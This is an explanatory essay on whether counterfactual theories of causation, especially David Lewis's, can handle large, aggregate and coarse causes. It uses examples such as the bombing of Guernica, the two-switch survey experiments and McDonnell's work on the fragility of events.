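# Whether counterfactual theories of causation can handle large-scale and coarse causes

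## Counterfactual theories of causation, and what makes a cause large or coarse

A counterfactual theory of causation explains what it is for one thing to cause another in terms of what would have happened otherwise. In the simplest version, one event caused a second if both happened and the second would not have happened without the first. David Hume stated the idea in 1748, writing of a cause that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". He thought this restated another definition, on which events like the cause are always followed by events like the effect, and philosophers mostly worked on that other definition for the next two centuries. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), empiricists distrusted the counterfactual version because claims about unrealised possibilities seemed too obscure to explain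 anything. In the early 1970s logicians worked out what would make such claims true, and the American philosopher David Lewis used their work to develop the best-known counterfactual theory in *Causation* (1973).

The standard examples of causation are mostly small and specific, such as a struck match, a shattered glass or an assassin's bullet. But people also say that a war caused a famine, that ten million votes brought down a government, or that the heat of a room made someone faint. A theory that works for the small, specific examples may not work for these.

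Lewis was analysing causation between particular events, not generalisations such as "smoking causes cancer". He wanted to say what it is to be one of the causes of an event, not to pick out the important one. The running example in Lewis's *Causal Explanation* is a car crash, whose causes include the icy road, the bald tyre, the drunk driver, the blind corner and the birth of the driver's paternal grandmother. So a critic can't object just that the theory counts a great many causes, and has to show that some of them are not really causes.

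### Closest possible worlds

Suppose that at eight in the evening Nora presses the switch on her kettle. A small lamp on the handle lights at once. Three minutes later the water boils, and the steam sets off the smoke alarm. Nothing else was about to set it off. Most people would say that pressing the switch caused the alarm to sound. A counterfactual theorist would agree, because if Nora had not pressed the switch, the alarm would have stayed silent. What makes that counterfactual true?

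Lewis's answer uses possible worlds: complete ways that things could have been, of which the actual world is one. Some of them resemble the actual world more than others do, and Lewis calls these closer. Write A □→ C for "if A were the case, C would be the case". Then:

*A □→ C is true if and only if either A holds in no possible world, or some world where A and C both hold is closer to the actual world than any world where A holds and C does not.*

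The first clause covers impossible suppositions and can be ignored from here on. Under the second, having A together with C takes less of a departure from actuality than having A without C. If there are closest worlds where A holds, C must simply hold in all of them. Lewis chose the longer wording because there might be closer and closer worlds where A holds, with no closest. Formally, he required only that any two worlds be comparable in closeness, though they may tie, and that no other world be as close to the actual world as the actual world is to itself.

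Adding to the "if" part of a conditional of this kind can change whether it is true. Collins, Hall and Paul, in *Counterfactuals and Causation*, compare these conditionals to directions. The closest town with a bank may have no hardware store, while the closest town with both a bank and a restaurant may be a different town that does have one. Likewise, it can be true that the water would boil if Nora pressed the switch tomorrow, but false that it would boil if she pressed it tomorrow during a power cut, because the added condition can lead to different possible worlds. This matters for large causes, because supposing that a whole war had not happened differs from supposing that one of its battles had not.

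Nothing so far settles which worlds are closer, and offhand judgments of similarity give bad results. The philosopher Kit Fine made the point with President Nixon and the nuclear button. Grant that if Nixon had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear war. A world where he presses it and some small fault stops the signal looks far more like the actual world than a world in ruins does, so on Lewis's rule the counterfactual seems to come out false. Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, replied by working backwards. He began with counterfactuals that are plainly true, asked what sort of similarity would make them true, and arrived at four priorities in descending order:

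1. Avoid big, widespread, varied violations of the actual laws of nature.
2. Maximise the region of space and time in which particular facts match the actual ones perfectly.
3. Avoid even small, local, simple violations of law.
4. Give little or no weight to merely approximate similarity of particular fact, even in matters people care about greatly.

The kettle example shows how these work. If the laws are deterministic, as Lewis assumed, then two worlds that both obey them are alike at all times or at none. One candidate for the closest world in which Nora does not press the switch matches the actual world perfectly until just before eight, when a few neurons fire in her brain that did not actually fire. This is a tiny violation of the actual laws, which Lewis calls a small miracle. The laws hold from then on, her hand stays in her lap, and the kettle stays cold. We can call this the quiet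 world.

The other candidates are all further from the actual world than the quiet world is. A world with no miracle would differ from the actual one at every earlier moment, so it has no region of perfect match and loses on priority 2. Another candidate matches the quiet world until three minutes past eight, when a second small miracle puts a spark in the alarm's circuit. The evening then sounds more like the actual one, but the kettle is still cold and Nora has no memory of touching it. The extra miracle achieves only a rough resemblance, so this world loses on priority 3. A perfect match after eight would require many more changes: heat in the water, a click travelling through the air, grease on the switch, the right reading on the electricity meter, a memory in Nora's head. Each trace needs its own miracle, and a world with so many loses on priority 1. The quiet world is therefore closest,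 and since the alarm is silent there, the counterfactual is true.

This has a known problem. Lewis needs restoring all the traces of an event to be much harder than preventing the event, but Collins and colleagues report a 2000 argument by Adam Elga that sometimes it isn't. Someone cracks an egg into a hot pan and it cooks. Suppose we keep everything after that moment as it was, shift a few molecules in one corner of the pan, and run the laws backwards. Un-cooking an egg takes precisely timed processes, and the small shift disrupts them, so (still going backwards) the egg stays in the pan and gets colder. The result is a world with one small miracle and the entire actual future, in which nobody cracked the egg. Collins and colleagues think the problem is serious but may be fixable, for example by giving weight to how entropy behaves across a whole world.

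### Dependence, chains and distinct events

Counterfactuals connect propositions, whereas causes are events. Lewis therefore pairs each event *c* with the proposition O(*c*) that it occurs. With ¬ for "not", an event *e* depends causally on a distinct event *c* when both of these hold:

*O(c) □→ O(e)* and *¬O(c) □→ ¬O(e)*

If *c* and *e* both occurred, the conditional "if *c* had occurred, *e* would have occurred" is automatically true, since the closest world where *c* occurs is the actual one and *e* occurs there too. So *e* counterfactually depends on *c* if and only if *e* would not have occurred had *c* not occurred.

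For Lewis, such dependence is enough for causation but not necessary. He defines a causal chain as a series of actual events, each of which depends on the one before, and counts *c* as a cause of *e* whenever a chain leads from *c* to *e*. The boiling depends on the pressing of the switch and the alarm depends on the boiling, so a chain leads from the pressing to the alarm. Lewis needed chains to deal with preemption, where a back-up cause would have acted if the actual cause had not (had Nora not pressed the switch, her flatmate would have). Preemption is the well-known problem for counterfactual theories. Large and coarse causes raise a different problem, in cases with no back-up cause.

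The theory does not need determinism either. In Lewis's postscripts to *Causation* (1986), *e* also depends on *c* if *e* would have been much less probable without *c*. "Much less" means less by a large factor, so a fall in *e*'s chance from 1% to 0.1% counts, just as a fall from 100% to 10% does.

Whether a counterfactual theory counts the lamp on the kettle as a cause of the boiling depends on which counterfactuals it allows. On Lewis's theory, the water would still have boiled if the lamp had not lit, because in the closest worlds where the lamp stays dark, the past is the same, Nora presses the switch, and the bulb fails. Lewis therefore rejects the claim that if the lamp had not lit, Nora could not have pressed the switch. A theory that accepted this claim could conclude that the water would not have boiled without the lamp lighting, which would absurdly make the lamp a cause of the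 boiling. Requiring causes to come before their effects would not prevent this result, since the lamp lights before the water boils.

Backtracking is reasoning from a change in the present to a change in its past causes. Lewis thinks it is sometimes correct. In one of his examples, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jim is too proud to ask for help after a quarrel. In some conversations it is right to say that if Jim asked Jack for help today, there would have to have been no quarrel. But people drop this reading as easily as they adopt it. Lewis bases his account of causation on the ordinary reading, on which the quarrel still happened and Jim somehow overcomes his pride.

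Requiring cause and effect to be distinct rules out another kind of false positive. If a man had not written "rr", he would not have written "Larry", but writing the two letters is part of writing the name, not a cause of it. Lewis's *Events* (1986) takes this case from Jaegwon Kim and adds one in which John says "Hello" too loudly. The loud greeting would not have occurred without the greeting, but nobody would call that causation, because the loud greeting cannot occur unless the greeting does. Two events are therefore distinct only if they are not identical, neither is part of the other, they share no part, and the occurrence of one in a place does not guarantee that the other occurs there.

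This condition rarely creates problems for small events, but it soon does for large ones. A wave of bankruptcies in the middle of an economic depression is part of the depression, so it cannot depend causally on it, even though it sounds right to say that the depression caused the bankruptcies. Lewis's postscripts offer what he calls piecemeal causation, in which earlier parts of the depression caused the various bankruptcies, and that is enough to let people say that the depression did. He thinks the counterfactuals about parts are also easier to assess, since they involve smaller departures from what actually happened, and he leaves it unclear what the depression as a whole might have caused. Lewis also observes that the entire history of the world, taken as one event, has no cause or effect, because nothing lies outside it. All causation occurs among its parts. Moving from a whole to its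 parts in this way is often sensible, but it leaves open when, if ever, a large event is a cause in its own right.

### Structural causal models and interventions

A second family of counterfactual theories relies on structural causal models instead of closest worlds. A structural causal model is a set of variables with equations that give the value of one variable in terms of others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now describes this approach as the most popular way of connecting causation with counterfactuals.

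The smallest useful model of Nora's kitchen has two variables. Let S be 1 if she presses the switch and 0 if she does not, and let B be 1 if the water boils and 0 if it does not. There is one equation:

*B := S*

The sign := shows that the equation runs in one direction. It gives the value B would have for each value of S, but it cannot be reversed to work out S from B. In fact S is 1, so B is 1. An intervention sets a variable from outside the model, overriding that variable's own equation if it has one and leaving the other equations unchanged. Setting S to 0 makes B 0, so the boiling depends on the pressing. Setting B to 0, perhaps by pouring the water away, leaves S at 1, so the pressing does not depend on the boiling. The lamp can be added as a third variable, with the equation L := S. Unscrewing the bulb sets L to 0 but leaves S and B at 1, so the model also rules out backtracking from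 the lamp to the pressing.

Interventions can also add a cause instead of removing one, as Lewis's test does. Andreas and Günther (2022) consider two neurons that both fire, either of which is enough to make a third fire. Removing either one makes no difference to whether the third fires. Andreas and Günther instead start from a model that contains the equation for the third neuron but no information about which neurons fire, and then intervene to excite one of the first two. The equation implies that the third neuron fires, so the excited neuron is a cause on their analysis.

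This approach gives up on defining causation in non-causal terms. Lewis wanted to define it using only what happens, the laws of nature and a relation of similarity. Someone who writes B := S rather than S := B already assumes that switches affect water and not the reverse, and pouring the water away is itself a way of causing something. Collins and colleagues discuss a similar shortcut for Lewis's own theory, which is to suppose an event away while holding fixed everything causally prior to it or causally independent of it. They accept that this might give the right verdicts, but it would make a counterfactual analysis of causation circular. Those who use structural models can accept the circularity, because they assume some causal knowledge and use it to get more, for instance about which particular events caused which. But they don't explain what makes the equations true.

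Large and coarse causes also raise different problems for the two approaches. A follower of Lewis has to say which events there are and what the closest world without a given event is like. A modeller has to choose the variables, decide how finely to divide their values, and say what counts as setting a variable.

### Large, aggregate and coarse

A large cause has many parts or a great extent in space and time. The standard example is a war. Lewis suggests that a war may be the sum of its battles, as a conference may be the sum of its sessions. He leaves open whether any events, however scattered and unrelated, add up to a further event, because he can find no argument to settle it.

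The idea of a sum needs care. Let a summed event be one that occurs exactly when each of several smaller events occurs. For two events *c* and *d*, with + for their sum:

*O(c + d) if and only if O(c) and O(d)*

An event that is the sum of its actual parts fails to occur if any one of those parts is missing. A war, as people ordinarily think of it, can occur without some of its actual parts. Without one skirmish, the sum of all the actual fighting would not have occurred, but the war still would have. Lewis says that a war might have consisted of different battles. "If the war had not happened" can therefore suppose a very small change or a very large one, depending on whether "the war" means that sum or the war as ordinarily understood.

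Aggregate causes consist of many similar contributions, such as the votes in an election or the emissions that warm the climate. Some are large, but others are small and brief, such as a show of hands in a committee of five. A war is large but not much of an aggregate, because its parts, such as a siege, a blockade and a mutiny, are not similar contributions to a total.

A coarse cause is one described with little detail, so that many finer states would count as it. It need not be large. "The target was red" is coarse even if the target is a small painted disc. If the disc is scarlet, then scarlet is the realiser of its redness, which means the fine-grained state in virtue of which the coarse state obtains on that occasion. The temperature of the water in Nora's kettle has a far more complicated realiser, the arrangement and motion of all the water's molecules. Coarse properties supervene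 on fine ones if they cannot differ without a difference in the fine ones. For example, two kettles of water that are alike molecule for molecule must have the same temperature, though two at the same temperature can differ in almost any molecular detail.

An aggregate can also be coarse, depending on how it is described. Suppose that in a committee of five, Ann, Ben and Cy vote for a motion and Dee and Eli vote against it. One candidate cause of the motion's passing is the sum of Ann's, Ben's and Cy's votes. Another is the total, the fact that exactly three members voted for it, which has ten possible realisers, one for each choice of three members from five. If Cy and Dee had swapped votes, the sum would not have occurred, but the total would have been the same. A sum behaves like a conjunction, so removing one part is enough to remove it, while a coarse state behaves like a disjunction,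 so removing it requires excluding every possible realiser.

Lewis is wary of disjunctive events, which would occur whenever any one of several alternatives did. Suppose Fred talks, and his talking makes Ted laugh. If there were also an event of Fred's talking-or-walking, then without it Fred would not have talked and Ted would not have laughed, so it would count as a cause of the laugh. Lewis thinks this is clearly wrong and concludes that there is no such event. Yet he accepts that stamping a foot may be an event, although one can stamp the left or the right. He requires that the alternatives not be too varied, but gives no exact limit. On his view, then, whether a coarse candidate for a cause is an event may depend on how similar the alternatives are.

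In this literature, "coarse" also describes a kind of theory of events. McDonnell (2015), in *Events and Their Counterparts*, describes a gathering in Ava's apartment. Fine-grained theorists count a loud party, a crowded party and a birthday party as three events, while coarse-grained theorists count one party with three descriptions. Both can still ask whether the loudness woke the neighbours, or just the party.

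Each kind of cause raises its own difficulties for the counterfactual test. A sum can pass because of one part even if the rest is irrelevant to the effect. The natural repair is to require that a cause contain nothing irrelevant, but it is hard to say what an irrelevant part is without already knowing what causes what. It is often unclear what would have to change for a large event not to have happened, especially if the event is fragile, meaning that any slight difference would have made it a different event. In an election won by thousands of votes, no single vote made a difference, though the votes together decided the result. When "red" and "scarlet" are both candidates for the cause of one effect, we need a way to decide how specific a cause should be, which is the question of proportionality. If the realiser is already enough for the effect, the coarse state may seem to contribute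 nothing. A room can have the same average temperature with the heat spread evenly or all in one corner, so there may be no single answer to what would have happened at that temperature. And if physics leaves even a minute chance that the water in an unswitched kettle boils, it may be false, strictly speaking, that the water would have stayed cold without Nora.

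## Events with irrelevant parts that still pass the counterfactual test

On 26 April 1937 German and Italian aircraft bombed the Basque town of Guernica and destroyed it. Suppose that during the raid a planet in a distant galaxy imploded, with no effect on the town. If we treat the bombing and the implosion as one scattered event, then on Lewis's theory that event is a cause of the destruction of Guernica. The philosopher Jens Harbecke, who published the example in 2021, calls this the problem of large causes.

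In this example, a single raid destroyed the town and no second raid was waiting in reserve, so there is no preemption. The theory correctly counts the raid as a cause, but it also counts the raid plus the planet as a cause.

### How the sum passes

The argument has four premises:

1. If the bombing had not occurred, the destruction would not have occurred.
2. There is an event that is the sum of the bombing and the implosion, and it occurs exactly when both of them do.
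3. Some world without the bombing is closer to the actual world than any world without the implosion.
4. An event is a cause of any distinct event that counterfactually depends on it.

Premise 1 is the ordinary verdict on the raid, and premise 4 is Lewis's. For premise 2 Harbecke appeals to Lewis's remark that a war may be the sum of its battles. The argument doesn't need every collection of events to have a sum, so long as some sums have irrelevant parts. What remains is to get from the first three premises to the claim that the destruction depends on the sum. Harbecke does this with a general principle, the first supplementation law. For any actual events *c*, *d* and *e*:

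*If ¬O(c) □→ ¬O(e), and some world without c is closer than any world without d, then ¬O(c + d) □→ ¬O(e).*

The proof starts from the fact that the sum of *c* and *d* fails to occur in exactly those worlds where at least one of the two is missing. Since some world without *c* is closer than every world without *d*, the closest worlds without the sum contain *d* and lack only *c*. They are therefore the closest worlds without *c*, where *e* does not occur. (The law also holds if there are closer and closer worlds with no closest, but the proof is longer.) The proof does not use any connection between *d* and *e*.

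Suppose that removing the bombing puts a world at distance 1 from the actual world and removing the implosion puts it at distance 5. These numbers are invented, and only their order matters. For now, "no bombing" means that no aircraft attacked Guernica that day.

| World | Distance | Does the town survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Bombing and implosion (actual) | 0 | No |
| Implosion only | 1 | Yes |
| Bombing only | 5 | No |
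| Neither | 6 | Yes |

The sum does not occur in the last three worlds. In the closest of these, at distance 1, the planet implodes but the aircraft stay on the ground and the town survives, so the destruction depends on the sum. If we test the implosion alone, the closest world without it is at distance 5, where the raid still destroys the town. So the implosion is not a cause of the destruction, although it is part of the sum, which is a cause.

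Harbecke supports premise 3 with Lewis's four priorities. A planet is enormous, so preventing its implosion should take a bigger miracle, or more changes of particular fact, than preventing an air raid. Size alone doesn't fully explain this, because a small miracle can prevent a very large event if it comes early enough, for instance by nudging a rock off its course a million years before. But a world with that miracle has already differed from the actual one for a million years by the time of the raid, so it does badly on Lewis's second priority, perfect match. Since a late miracle would have to be huge and an early one loses a great deal of match, the implosion is harder to prevent than the raid, and premise 3 looks safe.

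### Easy and hard removals

However, some irrelevant events don't meet the law's condition. Suppose that during the raid someone in Lisbon tosses a coin and it lands heads. A slightly different flick of the thumb would have made it land tails, so let the closest world without heads be at distance 0.5. In the closest world without the sum of the bombing and the coin's landing heads, the coin lands tails and the bombing still happens. The town is in ruins there, so the sum fails the test. The sum would also fail if the coin's landing heads were exactly as hard to remove as the bombing, because the town would be in ruins in some of the closest worlds but not in others.

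The coin and the planet are equally irrelevant to Guernica, yet only one of the two sums passes the test. The sums differ only in how large a departure from actuality it takes to remove the irrelevant part, and a test for causation should not depend on that.

Harbecke says that if such sums are causes, virtually every event will be part of a cause of almost every other event. This is close to right, even though the sum of the bombing and the coin's landing heads fails the test. The destruction of Guernica depends on many things besides the bombing, and some of them are extremely easy to remove. Perhaps the commander would have called off the raid if one nerve cell had not fired that morning, and the closest world without the firing is at distance 0.1. Then the sum of that firing and the coin's landing heads passes the test. An irrelevant event stays out of every such sum only if it is at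 least as easy to remove as each of the events on which the effect depends, and not many events are.

### Removing every part at once

A follower of Lewis could object that the argument uses the wrong supposition. To find out what a large event did, we should suppose all of it away, and not just whichever part is easiest to remove. On this proposal, the test for the sum of *c* and *d* is:

*¬O(c) ∧ ¬O(d) □→ ¬O(e)*

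The first supplementation law does not hold for this test. In a variant of the story, a second squadron also had orders to bomb Guernica, but a storm kept it on the ground, and the storm was harder to remove than the raid. Without the raid, the town would have survived because the storm would still have grounded the second squadron. Without the raid and the storm, the second squadron would have destroyed the town. So both conditions of the law hold, but the new counterfactual is false.

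Harbecke answers with a second supplementation law:

*If ¬O(c) □→ ¬O(e), and every closest world without c is also a world without d, then ¬O(c) ∧ ¬O(d) □→ ¬O(e).*

This is true because supposing *d* away as well makes no difference if *d* is already missing from the closest worlds without *c*. But the condition covers only irrelevant events that would not have happened without the real cause. Suppose the noise of the aircraft engines woke a sheepdog in the next valley. Without the raid the dog would have slept on, so the second law applies, and the sum of the bombing and the dog's waking counts as a cause of the destruction. The planet would have imploded with or without the raid, so the law doesn't apply to it.

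The planet case is still a problem under this proposal. The closest world with neither event is the one at distance 6, where no aircraft come and the town stands. Guernica would be destroyed in that world only if the planet's remaining intact somehow led to its destruction by another route. The sum of the bombing and the implosion therefore passes the new test without relying on any law, and so does the sum of the bombing and the coin's landing heads. The proposal makes matters worse for Lewis, because requiring every part of a sum to be absent allows irrelevant parts however easy they are to remove, whereas requiring only one part to be absent allows them only when they are hard to remove.

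The proposal is also odd because it needs a special rule for sums. It tests a sum by considering what would have happened if none of its parts had occurred, rather than if the sum itself had not occurred.

### Whether such sums are causes at all

Perhaps Lewis should accept the result, as he accepted that the birth of a driver's grandmother was a cause of a crash. The bombing plus the implosion could be another cause that nobody would bother to mention.

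Harbecke replies that the two cases differ. We hesitate to call the grandmother's birth a cause because mentioning it is rarely useful, and that hesitation goes away once we stop caring about usefulness, whereas our hesitation about sums full of irrelevant material stays. Harbecke also appeals to parsimony, citing Ockham's principle and Newton's rule that we should admit no more causes than are true and sufficient to explain the appearances. Lewis himself gives simplicity a role in deciding what the laws of nature are, so Harbecke thinks it would be strange if simplicity had no role in deciding what the causes are.

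It is doubtful that parsimony can rule out the sum as a cause. Someone who already accepts that the sum is an event, and that the destruction depends on it, posits nothing more by calling it a cause. The claim may also seem wrong for another reason. "The bombing and the implosion destroyed the town" suggests that each of them contributed, which is false whether or not the sum is a cause.

Lewis's chains give a better reason to reject the result. Suppose that a moon's collision with a planet in a distant galaxy set off the implosion. Without the collision there would have been no implosion, and so no sum of the bombing and the implosion. The sum therefore depends on the collision, and the destruction of Guernica depends on the sum. By Lewis's definition, this chain of dependence makes the collision a cause of the destruction. The theory is now wrong about an ordinary event, not just a strange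 sum. Lewis could avoid this by giving up chains, but he needs them to handle preemption.

Piecemeal causation does not help either. Lewis introduced it in the postscripts to *Causation* for large processes that fail the counterfactual test, such as the howl of a public address system with feedback, but Harbecke's sum is a problem because it passes the test.

### Whether such sums are events

The other obvious response is to reject premise 2. Perhaps no event has both the bombing and the implosion as parts, because they are so far apart and so unrelated. Lewis left this possibility open.

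Harbecke first replies that some scattered sums are causes. In 1813 the armies of Russia, Prussia, Austria and Sweden attacked Napoleon at Leipzig on four major battlefields that did not adjoin one another. Their joint attack was a scattered event, and it caused Napoleon's defeat. So being scattered can't disqualify the bombing plus the implosion as a cause.

A defender of Lewis could still look for a rule that admits Leipzig and excludes the planet. Requiring an event's parts to be close together would admit Leipzig, but it would also admit the sum of the bombing of Guernica and the turning of the tide that same day on the Biscay coast, a few miles away. That sum passes the counterfactual test because stopping a tide is much harder than stopping an air raid. The fighting at Leipzig seems to form a single event because the allied commanders were coordinating their attacks. That is a causal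 fact, and Lewis can't use causal facts to decide which events there are if he wants to define causation in terms of events.

Harbecke also argues that continuous events such as the Second World War, and not only scattered ones, have irrelevant parts. In another of Harbecke's examples, a carbon atom in the turf at a Super Bowl in San Diego would not have moved if the game had not taken place, but a run by the quarterback John Elway moved it, not the whole game. This example is less convincing because the scuffing of the turf is arguably part of the game, in which case Lewis's requirement that cause and effect be distinct rules the game out as a cause.

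One could also object that Lewis identifies events by their essences, the conditions a region must satisfy for the event to occur there, and that a sum may not have the right kind of essence. Harbecke grants that this is hard to settle in general, but points out that Lewis accepted wars and conferences as sums, so he must have thought that some sums qualify. A more drastic option is to allow only events the size of a point in space and time, which would exclude the planet sum but also every battle, conversation and kiss that Lewis wanted his theory to cover.

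### Whether every theory has this problem

Every theory of causation has to start with a choice of candidate causes, and structural causal models also give bad results when their variables are badly chosen. So it may seem unfair to count the planet example against Lewis's theory in particular.

Harbecke doubts that the two problems are the same, and adds that the theories can use different resources to solve them. A modeller can give the bombing and the implosion separate variables because everyone knows that planets in distant galaxies do not affect Basque towns. If a variable turns out to mix relevant and irrelevant matters, the modeller can divide it and try again. This relies on causal knowledge, whereas Lewis can exclude candidates only on non-causal grounds, and grounds such as "no supernatural events" don't exclude the planet.

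### Two switches and a light

The first supplementation law depends on a view about how to suppose that two things are not both the case. On Lewis's semantics, to suppose that the bombing and the implosion did not both occur, we consider the closest world where one of them is missing and ignore more distant worlds where the other is missing. It is unclear whether people reason this way.

Ciardelli, Zhang and Champollion (2018), in *Two switches in the theory of counterfactuals*, tested a closely related inference in an online survey. The survey described a long hallway with a light in the middle and a switch at each end. The light is on when both switches are up or both are down, and off otherwise. Both are currently up, so the light is on. Each participant judged one of five counterfactuals true, false or indeterminate, along with a control sentence saying that the light would be off if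 both switches were down. The control sentence is plainly false, and the researchers excluded anyone who didn't judge it false, which left 1,425 of the 2,299 native speakers of American English.

| If ... | the light would be ... | True | False | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A was down | off | 66.0% | 2.3% | 31.6% |
| B was down | off | 65.1% | 3.0% | 31.9% |
| A or B was down | off | 69.3% | 3.9% | 26.8% |
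| A and B were not both up | off | 22.0% | 36.6% | 41.4% |
| A and B were not both up | on | 21.5% | 31.5% | 47.0% |

The fourth row is surprising because only 22% of participants called its sentence true. Most participants thought the first two sentences were true. If they are, the light is off in the closest worlds where A is down and in the closest worlds where B is down. Any closest world where the switches are not both up must be one of these, so the light is off there too, and the fourth sentence should be true. This holds for every ordering of worlds by closeness, so adjusting Lewis's four priorities would not remove the conflict.

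In the original circuit, people seem to have considered the possibility that both switches were down, in which case the light would be on. They were not simply confused by "not both". In a separate test with both switches down, 81% agreed that A or B was down and 91% agreed that A and B were not both up, so people treat the two descriptions as true in the same circumstances. When Ciardelli and colleagues changed the circuit so that the light was on only if both switches were up, 85% accepted that the light would be off if the switches were not both up.

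Ciardelli and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals do not work by minimal change. On their account, a supposition calls some facts into question and holds the rest fixed. The facts in question may vary freely, with no preference for small changes. Supposing that A is down leaves B where it is, but supposing that A and B are not both up calls both positions into question, so all three alternatives matter (only A down, only B down, and both down).

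Neither they nor Harbecke apply this to sums of events, so the following application is an inference. The counterfactual to test is that the town would have survived if the bombing and the implosion had not both occurred. To evaluate it, we have to consider a world where the planet stays whole but the aircraft still come. The town does not survive in that world, so the counterfactual is not true, the sum fails the test, and the first supplementation law is invalid. A sum would pass only if removing any of its parts also removed the effect. This takes the theory some way towards Harbecke's proposed repair, which requires that a cause contain nothing irrelevant.

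Ciardelli and colleagues take an example from the linguist Luis Alonso-Ovalle that is even closer to the planet example. A farmer says that there would have been a bumper crop if the weather had been good or the sun had grown cold. Good weather is a far smaller change from what actually happened than a cold sun, so on Lewis's rule only the good weather should matter, and the claim should be true. But people reject it because a cold sun would ruin the crop. They would presumably also reject the claim that Guernica would have survived if there had been no bombing or the planet had not imploded.

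### Closeness or negation

The switches may not count against closeness. Schulz, in *The similarity approach strikes back*, attributes the problem to the word "not". On this view, "not both up" raises three separate alternatives (only A down, only B down, both down), and the consequent has to hold on each of them. Within each alternative, closeness works as Lewis thought.

Schulz tested this with 51 English speakers and a circuit where A was down, B was up and there was no electricity. Participants judged whether it was true that the light would still be off if the electricity was working and the switches were not both up. The switches were already not both up, so neither had to be moved, and both Lewis's account and that of Ciardelli and colleagues predict that the claim is true. But 53% of participants judged it false and 27% judged it true. The phrase "not both" was apparently enough to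 make them consider other positions for the switches.

Romoli, Santorio and Wittenberg's *Alternatives in counterfactuals* supports the same conclusion. Participants read about twins, Arthur and Bill, who are trying to balance a see-saw. With both twins on the left, people mostly accepted that the see-saw would be balanced if Arthur was on the right. They were much less willing to accept that it would be balanced if Arthur was *not on the left*, although the right was the only other place he could be. Participants were also asked to pick pictures of what the supposition would look like. After reading "on the right", 11% included a picture in which Bill had moved to the right as well. About half did so after the single negation "not on the left", and about three-quarters after "not both on the left".

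This is hard to explain if the problem lies with closeness, because the two sentences about Arthur describe the same change. Romoli and colleagues therefore keep minimal change and argue that negation raises alternatives, which depend partly on the question people think they are discussing. Ciardelli and colleagues had found no such drop when they replaced "down" with "not up" in their own sentences, but they had to discard 72% of the responses in that test, so the see-saw results look more reliable.

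There may also be a simpler explanation. Schwarz, in *Champollion, Ciardelli, and Zhang on de Morgan's law*, notes that about a fifth of participants said the light would be *on* if the switches were not both up, which suggests that they read "not both up" as "both not up". Excluding them raises the 22% to 28%, still far below the 69% for "A or B was down". Schwarz suspects that the wording changes which worlds people treat as close. "A or B was down" presents the switches as independent, while "not both up" draws attention to their joint position, so moving both may seem no bigger a change than moving one. Ciardelli and colleagues are wary of this kind of explanation, because it is unclear how anyone could test the theory if the standard of closeness can change with every sentence. Nor would it help Lewis, because his account of causation relies on one standard, fixed by the four priorities.

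So ordinary speakers probably would not accept the counterfactual that Harbecke's argument needs, at least in those words. The first supplementation law could still be true, because Lewis's definition of dependence concerns propositions, which he ranks by closeness, and not English sentences containing "not both". If Schulz or Romoli and colleagues are right, the law still holds for those propositions, and the sum of the bombing and the implosion passes Lewis's test.

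If Ciardelli and colleagues are right instead, a counterfactual theorist could use their semantics to exclude the planet. Lassiter argues in *Complex antecedents and probabilities in causal counterfactuals* that their account makes several wrong predictions, but Lewis faces a more basic obstacle. On their account, a supposition also calls into question whatever causally depends on the facts that make it false, which is why we don't hold the light fixed when we suppose that a switch is moved. We must therefore already know what causes what to know which counterfactuals are true, and this brings back the circularity that Lewis wanted to avoid.

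## What it would take for a large event not to have happened

In the Guernica example, "no bombing" meant that no aircraft attacked the town that day. But a much smaller change might be enough for the bombing not to have occurred. Suppose one pilot had released one bomb a second later. If the result would have been a different bombing, rather than the same bombing occurring slightly differently, then Guernica could still have been left in ruins in a world where the actual bombing did not occur.

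On a fragile standard, an event would not have occurred if its time or manner had been even slightly different, while on a robust standard it could have occurred later or in another way. Most standards fall in between, and Lewis thinks ordinary speech doesn't settle on one. If a singer has laryngitis, we can say that the organisers should postpone the performance, or that they should cancel it and put on another one later, and mean the same thing. According to Lewis, there are many candidates for what we call "the performance", some more fragile than others, and nobody has chosen between them.

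For wars, too, nobody has specified how much would have to change for the event not to have occurred. Until someone does, "if the war had not occurred" has no clear meaning.

### Fragile effects and fragile causes

If we treat effects as fragile, they have too many causes. In one of Lewis's examples, Boddie eats a big dinner and then some poisoned chocolates. The full stomach slows the poison, so he dies a little later than he otherwise would have. If his death is extremely fragile, that particular death would not have occurred without the dinner, so the dinner counts as one of its causes. Lewis also imagines a gentle soldier on a firing squad who does not shoot. Nine bullets would have killed the victim very slightly differently from the eight that were fired, so the soldier's not shooting would be as much a cause of the death as the shots were.

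If we treat causes as fragile, the opposite happens. Lewis points out in *Causation As Influence* that the closest world without a fragile event seems to be one where a near copy replaces it. If Nora had not pressed the switch on her kettle exactly when she did, she would have pressed it a fraction of a second later, and the water would still have boiled. Her pressing the switch would therefore not be a cause of the boiling. Lewis replies that when people suppose the cause did not happen, they imagine it "completely and cleanly excised from history", with no near copy left behind.

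### A different standard for causes and effects

McDonnell (2019), in *The Non-Occurrence of Events*, asks what complete excision involves and whether we should treat effects the same way. In his test case, Suzy throws a heavy red ball at a wine bottle and breaks it. The case assumes that the ball's colour makes no difference to the breaking. McDonnell then tries every combination of removing an event completely and merely changing it.

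| What we do to the throw | What has to happen to the breaking | Does the throw count as a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it completely | No aspect of it remains | No, because the glass keeps its colour |
| Change it in any way | It changes in some way | No, because a green ball would do the same |
| Change it in any way | No aspect of it remains | No, because a green ball would do the same |
| Remove it completely | It changes in some way | Yes |

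Suzy's throw was obviously a cause, so McDonnell concludes that a counterfactual theory needs one standard for the cause and another for the effect. We should remove the cause completely and ask whether the effect would have been different.

This needs refining. Removing absolutely everything about the throw would leave a vacuum where Suzy was standing, and a sudden vacuum would disturb everything around it. And because all matter exerts some gravity, removing almost any earlier event would make some tiny difference to the breaking, which brings back the problem of Boddie's dinner. McDonnell therefore counts only an event's essential features, meaning those that characterise it in the context of the discussion. An event wholly occurs if all of its essential features are present, and partially occurs if at least some of them are. Writing P(*c*) for "*c* at least partially occurs", his revised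 test is:

*¬P(c) □→ ¬O(e)*

In other words, if nothing essential to the cause had been present, something essential to the effect would have been missing.

McDonnell distinguishes the question of how fragile an event is from the question of how to imagine it not happening. Fragility determines how much an event could have differed and still occurred. Once we have settled that, we still have to decide whether to replace the event with a near copy or remove it altogether.

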